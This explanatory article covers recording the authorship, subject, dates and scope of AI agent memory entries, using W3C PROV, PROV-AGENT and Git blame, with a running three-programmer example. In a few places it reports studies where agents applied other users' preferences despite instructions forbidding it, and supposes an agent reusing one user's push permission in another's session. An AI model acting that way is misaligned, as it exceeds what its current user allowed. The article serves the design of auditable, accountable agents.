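# Tracking the authorship and provenance of evidence in AI agent memory

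## What must an agent know about where its evidence came from?

Provenance is the record of who or what produced an item, when, by what process and from which sources. Museums, hospitals and software projects have long kept such records. They matter to AI agents because one agent may work for several people in turn, using files, messages and stored notes written by those people and by programs. The agent then has to infer what one person wants from text that someone else produced. It can get this wrong even when there is no attacker and the only people sharing the workspace are a few honest colleagues.

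An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text, chooses the next action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt, which is the text it sends to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user. The model can draw only on the prompt and what it retains from training.

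Agents need memory because prompts have a maximum length and a new session usually starts without the text of the last one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) defines agent memory as the ability to "persist, organize, and selectively recall information across interactions". A memory entry is one item that an agent stores for use in later sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in Claude Code, the company's coding agent: files of instructions that people write, and notes that the agent writes itself based on corrections and preferences. The rest of an agent's evidence is in its workspace, such as a code repository or a shared drive. Files, documents, messages and commits (saved sets of changes to code) are workspace artifacts.

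All of this reaches the model as text, often without a record of its origin. In one of Bolin's examples, the model requests the command that prints a project's README file, and the program appends the file's contents to the prompt. The names of the people who wrote the file stay in the repository. Memory entries also lack this information by default. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports that the simplest systems paste retrieved entries directly into the prompt, and that the most widely adopted retrieval method ranks entries by their similarity to the current query and otherwise treats them as interchangeable.

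Messages in a Codex prompt carry a role ("system", "developer", "user" or "assistant", in descending order of priority). The role sets how much weight the content should have, but it does not identify who wrote it. For example, Codex gives the "user" role to the request that the person typed, to instructions that it has aggregated from several places, and to an automatic description of the working directory.

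### Alice's module, Bob's request

Take three programmers, Alice, Bob and Carol, who share a repository and a coding agent. In March Alice wrote a module that exports invoices, and Carol approved it. In April Alice had the agent fix a bug there, and the agent stored four notes for later sessions:

- "Export tests fail unless the local database is running."
- "Prefers helper functions without type annotations." (Type annotations state in the code what kind of value a function takes and returns.)
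- "Bob wants a docstring on every public function." (A docstring is a short description at the head of a function.)
- "OK to push straight to the main branch."

The docstring note originated in a remark Bob made to Alice in January. In June, Carol ran an automatic formatter over the whole repository, which changed quotation marks and line breaks in nearly every file. The repository also contains a file of the team's agreed coding standards.

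In September Bob asks the agent to add a spreadsheet export to Alice's module. He says nothing about style, so the agent has to guess what he would like from Alice's code, Carol's formatting, the April notes and whatever Bob has written elsewhere in the repository. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it may follow. The current user is the principal whose request the agent is now carrying out, which was Alice in April and is Bob in September.

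### What "whose is this?" runs together

One could fairly attribute the docstring note to the agent, Alice or Bob. Designers of health records met this problem early, since a clerk may type in what a relative reported about a patient. HL7's *Resource Provenance*, part of a standard for exchanging medical records, has separate fields for who acted, on whose behalf, which patient the data concern, when the activity occurred and when someone recorded it. The standard forbids naming the same party in the "who" and "on behalf of" fields. A companion vocabulary, HL7's *Provenance participant type*, lists roles for the "who" field. An author originates the content and is responsible for it, an enterer puts it into the system, an informant reports information that goes into it, and a verifier checks it. An assembler is a device that compiles existing information by algorithm, independently of any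 author.

Applied to the repository, the questions come apart as follows.

| Question | A line of the export module | "Prefers helper functions without type annotations" | "Bob wants a docstring on every public function" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced it? | Alice; Carol's formatter changed the layout | The agent | The agent |
| Whom is it about? | Nobody | Alice | Bob |
| Who supplied the information? | Alice | Alice, by correcting the agent | Alice, repeating Bob |
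| Who approved it? | Carol | Nobody | Nobody |
| On whose behalf? | The team | Alice | Alice |
| When did it happen or hold? | March | April | January |
| When did it enter the record? | March, then June | April | April |

The author of an item is the person or program that produced it, so the agent is the author of both notes. The subject, which some studies call the "owner", is the person the item is about or whose preference or account it records. Each missing answer can lead the agent to a different mistake.

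The annotation note has no name in it, because in April "the user" could only be Alice. The agent therefore takes the preference for Bob's and leaves out annotations that he may well want. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) documents a similar error in a retail benchmark: when a lookup matched two customers and returned the wrong one first, agents wrote to that customer's account and leaked their data. The researchers constructed the collision, so the result shows that the confusion can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. In agent memory, the error is often avoidable. So, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Credential Is It?* that an agent usually knows whom it is serving when it writes a note, so keeping the name in the text is a design choice.

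An agent can also be misled when it doesn't know who produced its evidence. If it doesn't know that a formatter chose the quotation marks, it will conclude that Alice prefers them. It may also read the note "Prefers helper functions without type annotations" as Alice's own words, when she only deleted the annotations from one function and the agent generalised. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, call for memories that separate raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories. The note about annotations is an inferred memory, but its wording doesn't show that.

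An agent also needs to know when a note is hearsay. The docstring note names Bob, so an agent with no record that it came from Alice will treat it as something Bob said directly. Alice may have misremembered, or Bob may have been talking about one project. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that exchange memories, which should treat a first-hand observation differently from a claim that an untrusted agent reports.

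Approval and delegation are easier to overlook. Nobody has checked the April notes, but if the store has no field for approval, they look as reliable as the team's coding standards. Carol ran the formatter because the team had chosen it. Without the "on behalf of" field, the double quotes look like Carol's personal preference, and the agent might conclude that Bob's new code doesn't have to use them.

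Each memory entry needs two time fields. Event time is when something happened or was true, and recording time is when it entered the store. Suppose Bob changed his mind in February and wrote in the team chat that obvious functions need no docstring. An agent with only recording times would see a February message and an April note, and would follow the April note, even though it repeats what Bob thought in January. Now suppose the agent imported the team chat only in August. If it had only event times, it would conclude when reviewing its old work that it had ignored Bob's message in April, although it didn't have the message then. Some memory products keep both dates. Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* describes a store that tracks when each fact was true and when the system took it in, and that marks superseded facts as invalid without deleting them.

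A memory entry also has a scope, which is the set of users, projects or agents for which it may be retrieved. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares several systems that keep memory per user and some that keep it per agent with the system it introduces, which shares memory across an organisation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's own notes belong to a working tree, which is a copy of the project's files on disk. If the April notes were scoped to Alice alone, her preferences about annotations would not affect Bob's session, but his session would also miss the warning about the database. If nobody records a scope, the agent may apply a preference Alice had for one module to the whole repository.

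### Four kinds of content

How much the missing fields matter depends on the item. The database note states a fact that is true or false regardless of who wrote it, and it is as useful to Bob as it was to Alice. Its subject hardly matters, but its author helps indicate how reliable it is, and its date matters a good deal because someone may have removed the dependency in July.

A record of a personal preference is useful mainly for the person it describes. Alice is the best authority on what she likes, but that doesn't make her note more informative about Bob. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system that shares procedures between users but keeps preferences private. For example, colleagues can reuse a coding procedure even though its contributor's naming convention may not suit them. Shared entries describe how to do a task and which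 preferences to look up, and the values come from the receiving user's own store. They tested the system on MemoryCode, a benchmark that scores, from 0 to 100, how well generated code follows one user's instructions from earlier sessions. Sharing procedures raised the scores of all four models by 0.2 to 2.9 points over purely local memory. A variant that also retrieved other users' preferences, labeled by source, scored 1.3 to 7.6 points lower than the private-preference design for every model. Some of that loss may be due to crowding, because other people's preferences could take three of the ten retrieval slots.

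Once a team has adopted a shared convention, it hardly matters who typed it. The agent needs to know which group adopted it and for which files. An older page of Claude Code's documentation, Anthropic's *Manage Claude's memory*, puts coding standards in a project file that the team shares and code styling preferences in a personal file that applies to all of one user's projects. The style of Alice's module is not clearly a team standard or a personal preference. Its helpers have no annotations because she dislikes them, but many programmers expect new code to match the code around it, and Bob may be one of them. He could prefer annotations in his own files and still want none here. The unannotated helpers are therefore weak evidence of Bob's taste but fairly good evidence of the module's custom. An agent that cannot tell taste from custom will either attribute Alice's taste to Bob or overlook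 the custom.

"OK to push straight to the main branch" is a permission, and for any permission or instruction an agent needs to know who had the authority to give it, to whom and for how long. AI developers write rules about authority into the documents that guide their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns each instruction an authority level and has the model resolve conflicts by level. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation. The model should treat instructions in other inputs, such as documents, search results and tool outputs, as information. On this reading, Alice's permission was an instruction in April, when she was the user. In Bob's session it is text that a tool has fetched,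 and it shows at most that Alice once allowed the agent to push directly while it worked for her.

Passwords show the problem most clearly because a stored password works no matter who uses it. In AppWorld, a simulated environment with 99 users, So and colleagues pooled 763 past logins and retrieved five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, the five notes included another user's credential. The agents rarely used these credentials in that setting, so the figure measures exposure rather than harm. But a credential can give an agent access to someone's account, while a fact such as "Alice's account exists" does not, and a store that labels both as "notes" gives the agent no warning of the difference.

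### Recording and weighing

Two problems follow, and solving one does not solve the other. The first is recording an item's author, subject, dates and other details of its origin when it enters the store, in a form that survives later edits. Formal provenance schemas exist for this. Wang and colleagues observe that if a system stores a memory without its source, later verification can inspect only the surface content. Systems also commonly lose provenance after storing an item. In a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory*, the makers of a competing system report that the memory system Mem0 loses provenance when it updates an entry, and that another, Memobase, deletes its sources.

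The other problem is how much to rely on an item whose origin is fully known. An agent must still judge how well Alice's habits predict Bob's, and a separate literature covers the rules for weighting such evidence. For instance, the module and the April note both indicate that helpers go without annotations, but both come from Alice, so the second adds little to the first. Agents can also misuse correctly labeled evidence. In an audit of failed outputs, Hu and colleagues found agents applying other users' preferences even though the labels named the source and the instructions forbade it. Wang and colleagues distinguish a memory's influence on an action from its support for that action, because a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. For example, an agent may leave annotations out of Bob's spreadsheet export because of a note that, properly weighted, gave almost no reason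 to do so.

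## How can the origin of a memory be written down?

An agent could record the origin of the docstring note as the sentence "Alice mentioned this in April and got it from Bob." A person can read that easily, but a program looking for every note that came through Alice would have to interpret free text. A provenance schema replaces such sentences with fixed types and relations. Many systems have adopted PROV, a provenance standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). According to Dublin Core, an organisation for metadata standards, a W3C group collected use cases in 2009 and 2010, and a successor group published twelve PROV documents in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the data model, and *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains it by example.

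### Entities, activities and agents

PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. It may be a person, an organisation or running software, so Alice and the program that fixes her bug are both agents in PROV's sense.

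In Gil and Miles's example, a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures and looks up the record of how the chart was made. One activity used a government dataset and a list of regions, and generated a set of figures by region. Another activity used those figures and generated the chart. Derek was associated with both activities and acted on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc. The record also attributes the chart to him. Betty can work backwards from the chart to the dataset, checking each step, and she knows whom to ask.

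Derivation needs more care, because an activity can use something that does not contribute to the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, the coding agent read the whole export module in April before it stored Bob's wish about docstrings, but the note does not derive from the module. A log of everything the agent read therefore lists more than the note's sources, and PROV does not specify how to identify those sources.

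Gil and Miles explain that attribution is shorthand for saying that the agent was responsible for the activity that generated the entity. Delegation, PROV's term for acting on behalf of another, can be limited to a single activity. The coding agent acted for Alice during the bug fix and acts for Bob in September, so a store that records only "acts for Alice" will be wrong by then. Since an entity has fixed aspects, a reworded note is a new entity that revises the old one. A store that overwrites its notes in place no longer has the old note for the revision to refer to.

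### The docstring note as a PROV record

Suppose that during the April bug fix Alice typed "add a docstring there, Bob wants one on every public function". In PROV-N, a notation meant for human readers, the origin of the resulting note looks like this:

```
agent(bob,         [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(alice,       [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(codingAgent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

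entity(remark,  [ex:said="January 2026"])
entity(message)
entity(note,    [ex:text="Bob wants a docstring on every public function."])
activity(bugfix)

used(bugfix, message, 2026-04-14T10:05:00)
wasGeneratedBy(note, bugfix, 2026-04-14T10:32:00)
wasDerivedFrom(message, remark)
wasDerivedFrom(note, message)

wasAttributedTo(remark, bob)
wasAttributedTo(message, alice)
wasAttributedTo(note, codingAgent)
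wasAssociatedWith(bugfix, codingAgent, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(codingAgent, alice, bugfix)
```

The hyphen marks an omitted optional item, here a plan that the agent followed. The application added the attributes whose names begin with "ex:". The date of Bob's remark is one of them, because times in PROV-N are full timestamps and Alice remembers only the month.

A program can read that the coding agent wrote the note at 10:32 on 14 April while working for Alice. It can also follow the two derivations back, first to Alice's message and then to Bob's remark, and identify the note as hearsay by counting the people on the path.

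PROV has no relation for recording whom an entity is about or who may retrieve it. In this record, the speaker at the end of the chain is also the subject. If Alice had typed "Carol hates long docstrings", the chain would still end at Alice, and only the wording of the note would identify Carol as the subject. PROV lets designers add an attribute such as "ex:subject", but another vendor's software will not be able to interpret it.

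Bob's change of mind in February is also awkward to express in PROV. PROV can record that an entity was destroyed or expired, but it has no relation for one entity contradicting another. The record therefore cannot connect Bob's February chat message to the note it undercuts.

### Prompts, responses and tool calls

The record above treats the bug fix as one activity, although it may have involved dozens of model calls and commands. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover those steps. It treats the AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool execution and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a description of the model (its name, provider and settings) and generates a response, which the record attributes to the AI agent. The record links each tool execution to the model calls that informed it. It also stores decisions as data attributed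 to the agent, so that later activities can use them and a reader can trace what followed.

For the docstring note, this would link the save command to the model response that requested it, and that response to the prompt that contained Alice's words. The prompt also contained the rest of the session up to then, so somebody would still have to find her sentence.

Souza and colleagues built the extension into Flowcept, an open-source system for recording provenance. Once a programmer adds a one-line marker to a tool's code and wraps the connection to the model, Flowcept captures inputs, outputs, prompts and responses as they pass through. This part of the record is much more trustworthy than an agent's own account of its sources because it doesn't rely on the model to report anything.

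Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, on a workflow that imitates the control of a metal 3D printer. For each printed layer, sensor data go to a physics simulation, and a further step scores the possible control decisions. A language model picks one, and its choice feeds into the decision for the next layer, so one mistake can spread through the whole print. They showed five queries, which let a user trace a decision back to the first sensor reading, look up the scores and reasoning behind the choice for layer 2, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, follow a decision's effects forward, and find where bad data entered and how far they spread.

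This shows that one graph can hold both the agent's steps and the ordinary computation around them. The paper gives no figures for the storage or delay that recording adds, and Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. More important for shared memory, the implementation records only an ID and a name for the agent, and the demonstration had no set of users with competing preferences. The model represents people and organisations through the campaign, its largest unit of work, which is too coarse to distinguish Alice's request in April from Bob's in September.

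In the review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir (2026) points out that PROV-AGENT mainly suits agents built on models that take prompts, but classifiers and other learned components make decisions without any prompt. For these decisions, Alnasir would record the model version, the exact input, the decision rule or threshold and the resulting action. In memory retrieval, for example, a similarity ranker might put Alice's annotation note into Bob's prompt. Explaining why requires the ranker's query, scores and cut-off, which the saved conversation does not contain.

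### Influence and support

PROV and PROV-AGENT record how things came about, but not whether a piece of evidence justified what the agent did with it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues add a way to record this. They represent an agent's run as a graph whose nodes are either artifacts with content, such as messages, memory entries and answers, or occurrences, such as tool calls and memory reads. Nine relations connect the nodes. Three (use, generation and derivation) come unchanged from PROV, four are stricter versions of PROV relations, and two (support and contradiction) are new.

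The scheme is useful because each relation has its own test. Suppose the agent's prompt included "Prefers helper functions without type annotations", and the agent wrote Bob's spreadsheet export without type annotations.

| Relation | How one establishes it | The annotation note and Bob's export |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Read the log | The note was in the prompt |
| Dependence | Remove the note, run the task again and compare | Depends on whether annotations now appear |
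| Derivation | Check whether one content is a transformation of the other | No, the code does not restate the note |
| Support | Have a third party read both contents and judge against a threshold fixed beforehand | The note says little about what Bob wants |

The log alone settles only the first row. Wang and colleagues stress that finer logging helps with neither dependence nor support, because dependence requires a rerun or some other way of tracking influence, and support is always a judgement. They advise designers of auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on making runs replayable and on a protocol for human annotation.

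In a shared repository, the dependence test can miss real influence. The helpers in Alice's module already lack annotations, so the agent may leave them out whether or not it sees the note. Either the note or the existing code would be enough to cause this, so removing only one of them changes nothing. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem, known as over-determination, when they discuss how to score a graph, but it will be common in shared workspaces because notes often describe habits that are also visible in the files.

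The support test can fail in a different way, because the third party reads only the two contents and the annotation note names nobody. Someone who sees "Prefers helper functions without type annotations" next to "Bob wants no annotations here" could reasonably decide that the second supports the first. Wang and colleagues also define a reduced view of the graph for checking evidence that omits the actors' identities and details such as response times. This does little harm when an agent serves one person. When it serves several, the person a note is about has to be identified in the note's content or in an attribute that the reduced view keeps, or an auditor will repeat the agent's mistake.

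Hearsay also causes trouble with dates. Their invalidation relation marks an item as no longer usable but keeps it on file, which is how Bob's February message should affect the docstring note. But the invalidating evidence must date from after the item was created. The message dates from February and the note from April, so the message cannot invalidate the note, even though it overrides the January wish that the note reports. To compare the dates correctly, the note must also include the date of the wish.

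Wang and colleagues applied the scheme to 71 works and found that few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as verification, safety checks and recovery from errors. None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue tests a complete chain from evidence through tools and memory to an action. System descriptions also include little about protecting records against later changes. All seven memory systems they rated have at least partial support for recording writes and retrievals, but none fully handles conflicts between entries or checks entries against evidence. The tools that do so monitor the agent from outside, and their findings are not kept after the session. Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether an entry can be traced to its source.

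These counts cover only a selection of the literature. Wang and colleagues started from fifteen chosen works and followed citations in both directions, so a system missing from their tables may still exist. They screened and rated the works jointly, without an independent second rater, and report no measure of agreement. Seventeen of the 71 works are preprints without peer review, concentrated in the areas where they found the sharpest gaps. The finding about combined uses is the least certain because their table lists only each system's primary purpose. The ratings record whether a feature is present, not how well it works.

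### A minimal record for a memory entry

Wang and colleagues ask that each write to memory record the type of source, a timestamp, the authoring agent, the supporting evidence, the operation that transformed it, a confidence value and the update history. This is a good list for an agent with one user. It leaves out the subject, the scope and the principal the agent was serving at the time. It also has only one timestamp, and the docstring note needs two.

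A record for shared memory can add those and remain small. It can omit confidence, which would usually be the model's opinion of its own note. It doesn't need a separate field for update history if each revision is a new entry that points to the old one. Approval normally happens after the write, so it is better stored as a separate event with the approver's name and a link to the entry. The remaining eight fields are filled in below for the annotation note.

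| Field | Value for the annotation note | In PROV | Who can fill it reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The coding agent | Attribution | The application |
| Subject | Alice | Added attribute | The model, choosing from known accounts |
| On whose behalf | Alice | Delegation, limited to the session | The application, from the login |
| Event time | 14 April, when Alice deleted the annotations | Time of the source | The tool if the source has a date; otherwise the model |
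| Recording time | 14 April, 10:32 | Generation time | The memory store's clock |
| Source pointer | The edit, in that day's session | Derivation | The application for the session; the model for the exact item |
| Method | Inferred | Type of derivation | The tool for quotations and scheduled summaries; otherwise the model |
| Scope | Alice's sessions | Added attribute | The application sets the limit; the model may narrow it |

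The agent writes nearly all the notes, so the author field is mainly useful when a person edits a note by hand or a separate program merges old entries overnight. The application can identify the source of each change and fill in the field without input from the model.

The application can also identify from the login whom the agent is serving. This is usually clear when a note is written, as So and colleagues observed about agents in general. The login works less well when a team shares one account or several people address the agent in a chat channel. The application then needs the sender of each message rather than the channel's login. For an unattended scheduled job, the sensible value is the person who set it up.

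The subject is the hardest field to fill in because it depends on what the text means, so a model has to read the text. Defaulting to the current user would be right for the annotation note but wrong for the docstring note, which Alice's session produced about Bob. The application can reduce errors by giving the model a list of team accounts, so that it can match "Bob" to a specific account, and by accepting "unknown" when two people share the name.

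The time of an event also depends on how the text is interpreted, unless the source has its own date. Edits and emails do, but the only date for Bob's spoken remark is "in January", from Alice's memory. An accurate record gives the month without inventing a day.

The source pointer can have two levels. The application can always record the session, since everything in the prompt when the agent wrote the note is a possible source. The model can then name the particular message or edit. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction with "candidate links", which show that content could have flowed from one item to another without asserting that it supports anything. The application can easily do a partial check of a pointer to an exact message by confirming that the message exists and that the agent had access to it.

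The same kind of check works for the method. Moreau and Missier define a quotation as a repeat of some or all of an entity, by its author or by somebody else. If a note is labelled as a quotation, a program can search the source for the words. A program that condenses old conversations on a schedule can mark its own output as summarised. For everything else, "inferred" is the safer default. Labelling a quotation as an inference does little harm, but labelling an inference as a quotation would record a guess based on one deleted annotation as Alice's stated opinion.

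Scope is partly a matter of permission, so the model should not be able to widen it. The application might let any team member retrieve notes about the repository but restrict notes about a person to that person's sessions. The model can propose a narrower scope, such as "only in the export module". If the model files a preference as a fact about the repository, the wrong user will still see it. The application can use the subject field to catch this error, because a note whose subject is a person should not be scoped to the whole team without a reason.

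### Storage, attention and self-reported fields

Eight fields of provenance may be excessive for a six-word note. Wang and colleagues list storage, privacy exposure, annotation work and system complexity as drawbacks of detailed provenance, but they don't measure any of them. Storage is probably a minor concern, since at roughly 400 bytes per record, the eight fields would take up 40 megabytes for 100,000 entries.

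Sources take more room than pointers, but a pointer is useless once its source is gone. Suppose a prompt grows steadily to 100,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) over 50 model calls during a session. Saving every prompt in full would take about 10 megabytes. But each prompt mostly repeats the one before, so saving only the additions would take about 0.4 megabytes.

Prompt space is scarcer than disk space, and every field shown to the model leaves less of it for the task. Ten full records of 100 tokens each would add 1,000 tokens to every request. The store can instead keep the full records outside the prompt, use the scope to filter entries before retrieval, and attach only a short label to each entry, such as "Alice, inferred, April". The model can request the full record when two notes conflict.

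Privacy is harder to handle. The pointer on the docstring note leads to Alice's April conversation, which may contain things about Bob that she would not want him to read. Wang and colleagues recommend access controls, time limits on keeping traces, and selective disclosure. Here, Bob's session could show that the note came through Alice without giving access to the conversation. If Alice deletes the conversation, the store must either keep a note whose origin nobody can verify or delete the note too.

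The objection about self-reporting is the most serious. Wang and colleagues rank self-reported links as the weakest kind, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. Of the eight fields, the model supplies the subject, the exact source, often the event time and often the method. A wrong subject can do more harm than a missing one, because an agent that reads "subject: Bob" on Alice's preference has a reason not to ask Bob, while "subject: unknown" would give it a reason to ask. Signed records would not help, since a signature shows only that nobody has changed an entry, not that the entry was right.

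But the objection applies to only part of the record. Software supplies the author, the principal served, the recording time, the session and the outer limit of the scope without interpreting the note. Those fields alone show that the annotation note arose while the agent was working for Alice, which should make an agent hesitate to apply it to Bob. The remaining fields are worth keeping if a reader can see who filled them in. PROV supports this with bundles. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that counts as an entity and can have its own author and date. The application can put its statements in one bundle and the model's in another. If the team finds that the model confuses people who share a first name, it can discard every subject the model assigned and still know whose session each note came from.

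## What does version control say about who wrote a line of code?

Alice's team uses Git, a version control system that records a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit has a named author, so an agent can look up who last changed a line of code without relying on a memory entry. But the named author may not have written the line, and may not like how it looks.

### What a commit records

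A Git commit contains the IDs of its parent commits, a name, email address and date for the author, the same for the committer, and a message. Simplified, the April bug fix might look like this:

```
parent     5d20f7c1
author     Alice <alice@example.com>    14 April 2026, 10:40
committer  Carol <carol@example.com>    15 April 2026, 09:05

Fix rounding in invoice export

Co-authored-by: Coding Agent <agent@example.com>
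```

The handbook *Pro Git*, quoted in the mailing-list thread *The difference between author and committer?*, defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. Here Alice finished the change on 14 April and Carol added it to the main branch the next morning. The two dates correspond roughly to the event time and recording time of a memory entry. Git has no standard field for approval or for the principal on whose behalf someone acted. The two names and dates also don't show whether Carol read the change closely before adding it.

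The last line is a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the message. A commit has one author field, so people use "Co-authored-by" trailers to credit anyone else, and several coding agents add one for themselves. A trailer covers the whole commit, so if Alice typed one function and the agent typed another, it doesn't show who typed which.

Git doesn't check any of these names. It reads them from environment variables or from the settings "user.name" and "user.email", and if it finds neither, it can fall back on the computer's user name. A program running on Alice's laptop therefore commits as Alice unless somebody configures it differently. Commits can also carry a cryptographic signature, which proves that the signer had access to a particular key. An agent that can use Alice's key can also sign as Alice.

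### How blame picks an author

The command git blame labels each line of a file with the commit that last modified it. It compares the current version of the file with the version in the parent commit and assigns any line that isn't in the parent to the newer commit. It then repeats the comparison for the remaining lines, one commit further back each time, until every line has a commit.

In March, Alice wrote a function with two lines:

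```
def export_row(invoice):
    return {'id': invoice.id, 'total': invoice.total}
```

In June, Carol's formatter replaced the single quotes and put each item on its own line. Blame now gives this:

```
a41c9e02 (Alice 2026-03-11 1) def export_row(invoice):
7be3d510 (Carol 2026-06-08 2)     return {
7be3d510 (Carol 2026-06-08 3)         "id": invoice.id,
7be3d510 (Carol 2026-06-08 4)         "total": invoice.total,
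7be3d510 (Carol 2026-06-08 5)     }
```

Blame attributes four of the five lines to Carol, although she made no decision about what the function returns. An agent trying to find out why the export leaves out the currency would ask the wrong person. This also happens in real projects, and the documentation for the Chromium browser project's *git hyper-blame* tool demonstrates it on a file where blame attributes almost every line to a formatting change. Leith (2026) points out in *Between the Commits* that researchers who use blame to find the commit that introduced a bug have the same trouble.

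Blame also covers only lines that still exist. In April the agent drafted a function with type annotations and Alice deleted them, which is the best evidence of her taste. If the draft had already been committed, a search through past changes can find the deletion. If Alice deleted the annotations before committing, the repository contains only the function without them. Leith studied a 21,000-line tool that Anthropic's Claude models wrote entirely, and found that 14.3% of code-generation events contained a real error that the tests caught before any commit, so only the session transcripts show those errors.

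### Ignoring a commit and following moved code

Git has several options for ignoring changes like Carol's. The simplest, "-w", ignores differences in whitespace when comparing versions. It would ignore a change of indentation, but not new quotation marks or a line split into four.

The option "--ignore-rev" takes a commit ID and assigns blame as if that commit had never happened. According to Git's manual, lines that the ignored commit changed or added are blamed on the previous commit that changed that line or nearby lines. If Carol's June commit is ignored, Git should attribute the body of the function to Alice again, though this is partly guesswork because one old line has become four new ones. Git can mark a reassigned line with "?" and a line that it cannot reassign with "*", but unless somebody turns these marks on, an agent reading the blame output cannot tell which attributions are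 guesses.

The repair also introduces a new mistake, because blame now attributes the line with "id" in double quotes to Alice, although the quote style came from the formatter. Ignoring the commit makes blame more accurate about who wrote the content but less accurate about the source of the layout, so an agent interested in layout should look at the formatter's settings.

Teams usually list such commits in a file named ".git-blame-ignore-revs". GitHub applies the file automatically in its blame view if it is in the root folder, as GitHub's *Viewing and understanding files* explains. On a programmer's own machine, somebody has to point Git to the file with a setting, according to the consultancy Test Double (2022). That setting is not copied with the repository, so an agent that starts from a fresh copy of the code will see Carol's name where Alice sees her own on the website. The commits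 in the file also have to be chosen carefully. The 3D graphics project Blender's *git-blame-ignore-revs* accepts mass spelling corrections and automated changes that are strictly "no functional change". If Carol had fixed a bug in the same commit as the formatting, ignoring that commit would hide her fix.

Git follows renamed files automatically, but if Bob moves Alice's helpers into another file, plain blame attributes them to Bob. The option "-M" finds lines that moved within a file, and "-C" also finds lines from other files that changed in the same commit. Repeating "-C" three times extends the search to other files in any commit. To avoid chance matches, Git requires at least 20 alphanumeric characters for a move within a file and 40 between files, unless the user sets other limits. The line "def export_row(invoice):" has 19, so if Bob moves only that line, blame attributes it to him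 by default, even with these options.

### Rebases and squash merges

Programmers usually work on a branch, a separate line of commits, and merge it into the main branch when the work is ready. Some ways of merging replace the original commits with new ones.

A rebase copies the commits one by one onto the end of the main branch. When GitHub added this option to its site, its *Rebase and merge pull requests* explained that the author stays the same and the person who merges becomes the committer. The copies have new IDs because GitHub always updates the committer information. Blame still lists Alice as the author after a rebase, but anything that refers to the old commit by its ID, such as a memory entry's source pointer, now points to a commit that isn't on the main branch. The old signatures don't carry over, because each one covers the exact contents of one commit.

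A squash merge loses more because it combines the whole branch into one commit. Suppose Alice's April branch had three commits: one by Alice with a new test, one by the agent with the fix, and one by Carol with a corrected error message. After a squash, Git attributes every line to one author, and the others appear only in trailers, if at all. GitHub's documentation warns that the IDs of the original commits are lost. No blame option can recover who wrote which line from the main branch, because the original commits are not in its history.

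### Why an author may not prefer the style

Even when blame finds the right person, the style of a line may have come from somewhere else.

| Where the style came from | Example in the export module | Where an agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A formatter or linter (a program that checks code against style rules) | Double quotes | The tool's settings in the repository |
| A reviewer | Carol asked Alice for longer variable names | The review discussion, which is outside Git |
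| Copied code | Alice pasted a date function from Carol's module | Blame with "-C" |
| A coding agent | The April rounding fix | A trailer if there is one, or the session log |

Review strongly influences the code that agents write. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of pull requests (proposed changes that await review) from Claude Code, in which 45.1% of the merged pull requests went through further changes, including bug fixes and adjustments to project conventions. It also cites a study in which people guided the agent or enforced conventions more often than they edited the code themselves. Much of the code that ends up in a repository is therefore written that way because the project required it.

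An agent can still learn something about a programmer's taste from code if it considers which choices the programmer was free to make. The formatter sets the quotation mark style, but it doesn't add or remove type annotations, so someone chose to leave them out of Alice's March functions. If no reviewer asked for that and Alice typed the functions herself, the omission is reasonable evidence of her taste. The April function is weaker evidence because the agent read the module before writing it and may have imitated the existing code. How much any of this should change a guess about Bob depends on how the evidence is weighted.

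### Agents that commit under a person's name

All of this assumes that an agent can tell its own earlier work from Alice's, which it often can't. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that agents leave on GitHub and reports match counts from October 2025. About 2.7 million commits contained the email address that Claude Code puts in its trailer. OpenAI's Codex had 2.1 million matches for its branch names but only 305 commits with its email address, so a search for trailers would miss nearly all of its work.

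Users can also change or remove these traces. Horikawa and colleagues report that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, that the code editor Cursor lets users and administrators disable its trailer, and that one popular editor changed its default for crediting GitHub's Copilot in three consecutive releases. A trailer may therefore be missing because a person wrote the code or because someone changed a setting.

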